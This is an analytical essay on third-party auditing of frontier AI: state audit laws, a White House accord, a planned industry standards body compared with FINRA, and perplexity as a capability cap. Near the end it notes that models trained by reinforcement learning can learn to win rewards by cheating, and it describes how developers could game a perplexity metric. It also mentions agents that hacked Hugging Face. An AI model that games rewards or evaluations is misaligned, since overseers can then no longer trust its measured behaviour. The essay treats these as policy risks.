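SB 813 creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation qualifies and when it loses its status. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organisations may charge market rates to the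 companies they assess, provided payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report changes in their funding every year.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a new commission would have written minimum standards for AI systems and a second, more advanced set for safety. Amendments on 24 August removed both. BSA, an association of software companies, welcomed the cuts but thought it premature for a single state to approve auditors. The final law therefore has a procedure for approving assessors but no state safety standard for them to apply.

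The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's official source. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has a co-author who works at Fathom. Private groups can evidently shape the rules for checking AI as well as the standards themselves.

The second law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell such audits without registering. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some rules and answer to their own state board.

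Registration identifies auditors and makes it possible to punish them, but doesn't show that they are competent. The law also prohibits auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban to the following 12 months. Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to join the client can apply as soon as the report is finished.

Illinois will require audits but will have no system for licensing auditors. California will have such a system, though it will not require audits. A developer could use a California-approved auditor to meet the Illinois requirement, but the first Illinois audits may begin before California has approved any auditors.

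### What a bad audit law can do

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, supports outside scrutiny but warns that poorly designed schemes can do harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report didn't prove a violation.

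CDT thinks a bad scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each danger applies to the new state laws. The Illinois audit could miss an important risk if the developer left it out of its framework. The act covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore give a favourable report to a company whose chatbot had harmed many users one at a time.

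The risk that audits will protect companies is greater in California. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, then show a favourable report to the jury. The provision is weaker than a safe harbour, and an injured person could use a critical report against the company, but the company is more likely to know which audits exist.

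CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to design an evaluation that measures what the assessor intends. Licensing can't solve this technical problem, because even a qualified and honest auditor may use a poor test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes requiring evidence that any assessment method is usable and effective. Until that evidence exists, a state that approves an auditor's methods may be officially backing tests of unknown value.

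### Other states, Congress and Britain

Other governments are still deciding what to require. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a way to license AI auditors. Lawmakers there may consider a bill early in 2027.

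Massachusetts could go further than Illinois by having independent evaluators examine the models as well as the company's compliance. Its Senate voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers began negotiating on 30 July and were still negotiating in early December. The proposal will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January.

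The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would establish licensed verification organisations nationwide. An assessor would check a developer's compliance and judge whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. This would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass just by following an undemanding framework. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would analyse the assessors' reports.

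But the draft's definition of adequate is hard to apply. Under it, a developer's safeguards would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. An assessor who puts the annual chance of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model. One who puts it at 1 in 400 would get $25 billion and fail it. Nobody can currently estimate such chances precisely enough to say which assessor is right, so developers would have a strong reason to look for an optimistic one. The draft also has a section on bringing state laws on AI model development under federal control, which could displace the audit duty in Illinois.

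The British government has been more cautious. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favoured eventually creating a professional certification or registration scheme for individual assessors. It thought accrediting whole firms would be difficult while the technical standards were immature. It planned to start with a group of experts who would draft a code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and set out what information companies should give assessors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assessment, but none of these measures requires developers to give assessors access.

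### An auditor for the auditors

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep AI auditors honest, as it does for large accounting firms. It points to Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The example also shows that punishment can come late, after investors have relied on false accounts. Brundage and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest in accounting have persisted since the reforms that followed Enron.

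One of those reforms created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies and can penalise them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation bodies already oversee ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in a similar way. Those certifiers examine a company's processes, but a frontier AI auditor also has to understand dangerous capabilities.

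Such a body could repeat part of each audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If it re-ran a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the model, an auditor who had invented results would face a real chance of being caught each year. It could also assign auditors from an approved list and require developers to pay into a common fund. California's agency will have some of the necessary powers over the auditors it approves, but SB 813 doesn't require it to repeat their work and lets the companies they assess keep paying them.

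## How the AI industry is organising to regulate itself

In September 2026 six AI developers promised President Donald Trump that they would hire outside auditors and agree on safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are separately planning a body that would certify such auditors.

### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Most were chief executives, but OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk signed for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both published safety frameworks, did not sign.

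The text fills about a page. According to the extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Mascellino's summary, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
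- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors

Public companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. This would be a change for some AI developers, since most of the safety frameworks SaferAI scored included no role for internal auditors.

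An auditor under the accord would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company itself decides what the controls are meant to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. Under the accord, a developer that planned to test for biological weapons risk once a year could pass by doing so. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

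The accord has no penalty or enforcer, and it had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's audit firm would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the omission still matters because nothing in the accord would clearly stop a developer from having its controls assessed by the consultancy that designed them.

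*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

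Existing law may give the promises a little force. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and shareholders of a listed company might sue over it. A company that hired a lenient auditor and said so truthfully would face little risk of either.

### Deadlines for December and January

A White House AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, two months after the accord, the task force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, took part in place of xAI.

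By 31 December each company must have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for being late. The dates make failure easier to see, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They therefore have to hire auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine, which is an awkward order. Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified firm, check its conflicts of interest and negotiate access to confidential models, so companies will be tempted to choose firms that already work for them.

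### The federal testing framework

The government has a separate scheme for testing models before release, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period for government review before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement.

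Developers had some success in shortening the government's review of models. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and briefed a group of companies three days later. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on reports and people familiar with the process. The framework apparently covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model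 in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's employees.

That last rule could be stricter than anything in the accord. Developers often use new models internally before selling them, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face relied partly on an unreleased one. Limiting such use for up to 30 days would reduce a danger that tests of finished products miss. But outsiders can't tell how firm the rule is or whether a company could negotiate an exception.

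Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to decide whether to take part. Before the August briefing, Semafor noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join a scheme without having seen its terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Some of them worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". If enough customers do, companies could need a voluntary review to compete, and those unable to get one would be at a disadvantage.

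On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They warned that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves.

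The letter draws a sensible distinction. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the consequences of a bad result, so those can be published.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than ten weeks after officials had finished it. The paper's title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint. The order gives officials no legal power to block a release, but a company that wants federal contracts may hesitate to ignore their objections.

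### A Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The industry's own standards body began as a proposal for a more official one. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, and expected the industry to provide most of its funding. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

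The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By late September the companies had decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch their standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In early December the body was still only a plan.

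The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

A body that certifies auditors would address the gap that Desai found in the accord, but probably too late for the first round. The six signatories have to hire auditors by 31 December, and the body may not exist by then. Once it does, the auditors its founders chose could fall short of its standards. It would then have to embarrass the companies that pay for it or change its standards to fit their auditors.

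### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA is also a private organisation funded by its industry, so the comparison is reasonable. But it has legal powers that the AI companies can't give themselves.

| Source of force | FINRA | Standards Authority as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Yes, the Securities Exchange Act | None |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for almost every firm that deals in securities with the public | None reported |
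| Public approval of rules | Yes, by the SEC | None, since the plan excludes government oversight |
| Power to fine and expel | Yes, subject to SEC review | Not set out |

These powers depend on each other. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, partly for giving customers misleading information. Robinhood could not avoid the penalty by resigning, because a brokerage that leaves FINRA generally loses the right to do business with the public. If the AI body fined Google, Google could leave and still release its next model.

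SEC approval limits what FINRA's members can do for themselves. The SEC reviews FINRA's proposed rules much as it reviews a stock exchange's. A brokerage can appeal against a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a company out of business without that review. An AI authority with similar powers would probably need a similar public supervisor.

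FINRA's history suggests how a voluntary body could gain power. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC in 1939 under a 1938 law. Brokers did not have to join, but the law let members deny non-members the discounts that dealers usually gave each other, so staying out was expensive. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

The AI companies could try something similar without Congress. A cloud provider might rent large clusters of chips only to members, or a big customer might buy only from members. State laws could help too. Texas's safe harbour accepts any nationally recognised risk management framework, so a standard from the new body might qualify without anyone in Texas approving it. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they take account of national standards, so developers would find the body's standards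 hard to ignore.

### The case for an industry body

The best argument for a common regime is that developers could lose less money by being cautious. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its main reason was that less careful rivals would carry on. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $300 million in lost customers if its rivals release models in the meantime, but only $50 million if everyone waits. A developer that thinks the extra testing is worth $100 million will not do it alone, but will support a rule that requires everyone to do it.

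A common rule would also help with a problem that Stelling and colleagues identified, in which companies push each other's risk limits upwards. They could not do this if one body set a fixed limit for all of them.

Supporters can also argue that the developers know their models better than any legislature does and can pay for the engineers and computing power that large-scale testing requires. A private body could rewrite a test in weeks, while JTC 21 took five years to complete its first standard for the AI Act. The federal alternative had stalled, so in September the realistic choice may have been between an industry body and no body at all. A working body would give Congress tested rules to adopt later, as the NASD did for brokers.

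The same example shows why the body would need some power over its members. A company that breaks the rule gains most when all the others comply, because if they wait a month, it gets a month without competition. A voluntary agreement among a few developers might still hold if they could quickly detect cheating and respond by releasing their own models. It would be weakest when one company believed it was about to take a permanent lead.

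### Smaller developers and the charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest, since its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve in the SaferAI study and a strict common standard might cost it a lot. This interest doesn't answer his objection, because the three companies planning the body all compete with Cohere.

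Even honest rules could hurt small companies by imposing fixed costs. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost 5% of revenue for a developer with $20 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The body could limit the problem by applying its expensive requirements only to the most capable models, as SB 53 does with its thresholds.

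Rules can also favour one business model over another. A requirement to monitor every user's requests would be easy for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that publishes its weights, because it can't see what people do with their copies. There may be a good safety reason for such a rule, as nobody can recall published weights. But a board made up of companies that sell closed models would be more easily persuaded by that reason, because the rule would also hold back their competitors.

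Bill Gates and other critics worry instead that self-regulation won't be enough. A body could be both too weak to control its members and strong enough to crush their rivals if the founders can leave whenever they like while smaller companies need its approval to reach customers.

American courts have dealt with this kind of abuse before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private fire safety code that many states and cities adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that antitrust law did not apply because they were trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

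SEC supervision gives FINRA some protection from antitrust lawsuits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them. By regulating themselves without the government, the AI companies give up a likely source of that protection.

The antitrust risk to members of an industry body depends on what they agree to do. Common methods for testing models and reporting incidents are fairly safe if the process is open and outsiders can object. Agreements to delay products or deny chips to non-members would give the body real force, but they would be much riskier.

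### What went wrong at the NASD

Legal powers did not always make financial self-regulation work. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD owned. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense.

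The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms, which settled in 1996. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules against its dealers. The NASD had statutory backing, compulsory membership and the power to expel members, but the dealers it supervised had too much influence over it. As part of the remedy, the NASD separated its regulatory staff from the stock market and gave people from outside the industry more seats on its board.

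An AI authority could adopt both reforms from the start by reserving most board seats for people with no financial interest in a developer and separating the staff who investigate members from those who work with them on tests. It would still need data that outsiders can check. Christie and Schultz could expose the dealers because share prices were on record, whereas the results of most AI safety tests stay within the companies.

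FINRA later missed frauds at the edge of its authority, including Bernard Madoff's. It examined his brokerage, but the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA did not regulate. An AI body that certified only pre-release tests could similarly overlook models that developers use internally.

### Choosing a yardstick

Even a well-designed body would need to agree on what to measure. For example, a limit on how capable models may become requires a measure of capability, and perplexity is one candidate.

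Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it hasn't seen, one word at a time (or one fragment of a word), and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

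Perplexity appeals to regulators because it is a single number. Two assessors with the same model and the same passage should get the same result, which is rarely true of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. It is also hard to predict text well without knowing a lot. To guess the last line of a chemistry paper, for example, a model needs to know some chemistry.

Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do. One might be a plain text predictor, while the other has also been trained on millions of programming tasks and can use a computer for hours. The second would be far more dangerous if used for hacking, but a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would not distinguish between them. Developers that had reached the limit would have a reason to seek further gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model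 for completing tasks instead of predicting text. A model trained this way can learn to win rewards by cheating, so a cap meant to improve safety could favour a riskier way of training.

A model's perplexity score could be simple to game. Suppose a developer adjusts the model's output to halve the probability of each correct word and spread the other half over thousands of wrong ones. Perplexity doubles, which makes the model look much less capable, but it can still rank the correct word first nearly every time, so its answers hardly change. An assessor with full access to the model could detect this, but one who saw only the reported probabilities might not.

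These objections apply more strongly to using perplexity as the only limit than to using it as one of several measures. Developers could also test how long a task a model can complete, or how well it finds security flaws. But they would then need a rule for cases where the measures disagree, and they would lose the main advantage of using a single number.

A shared cap would also revive the antitrust problem, whichever measure the companies chose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers that agreed to hold back their best products would be making a similar argument, which would be much safer to make to Congress than to a court.
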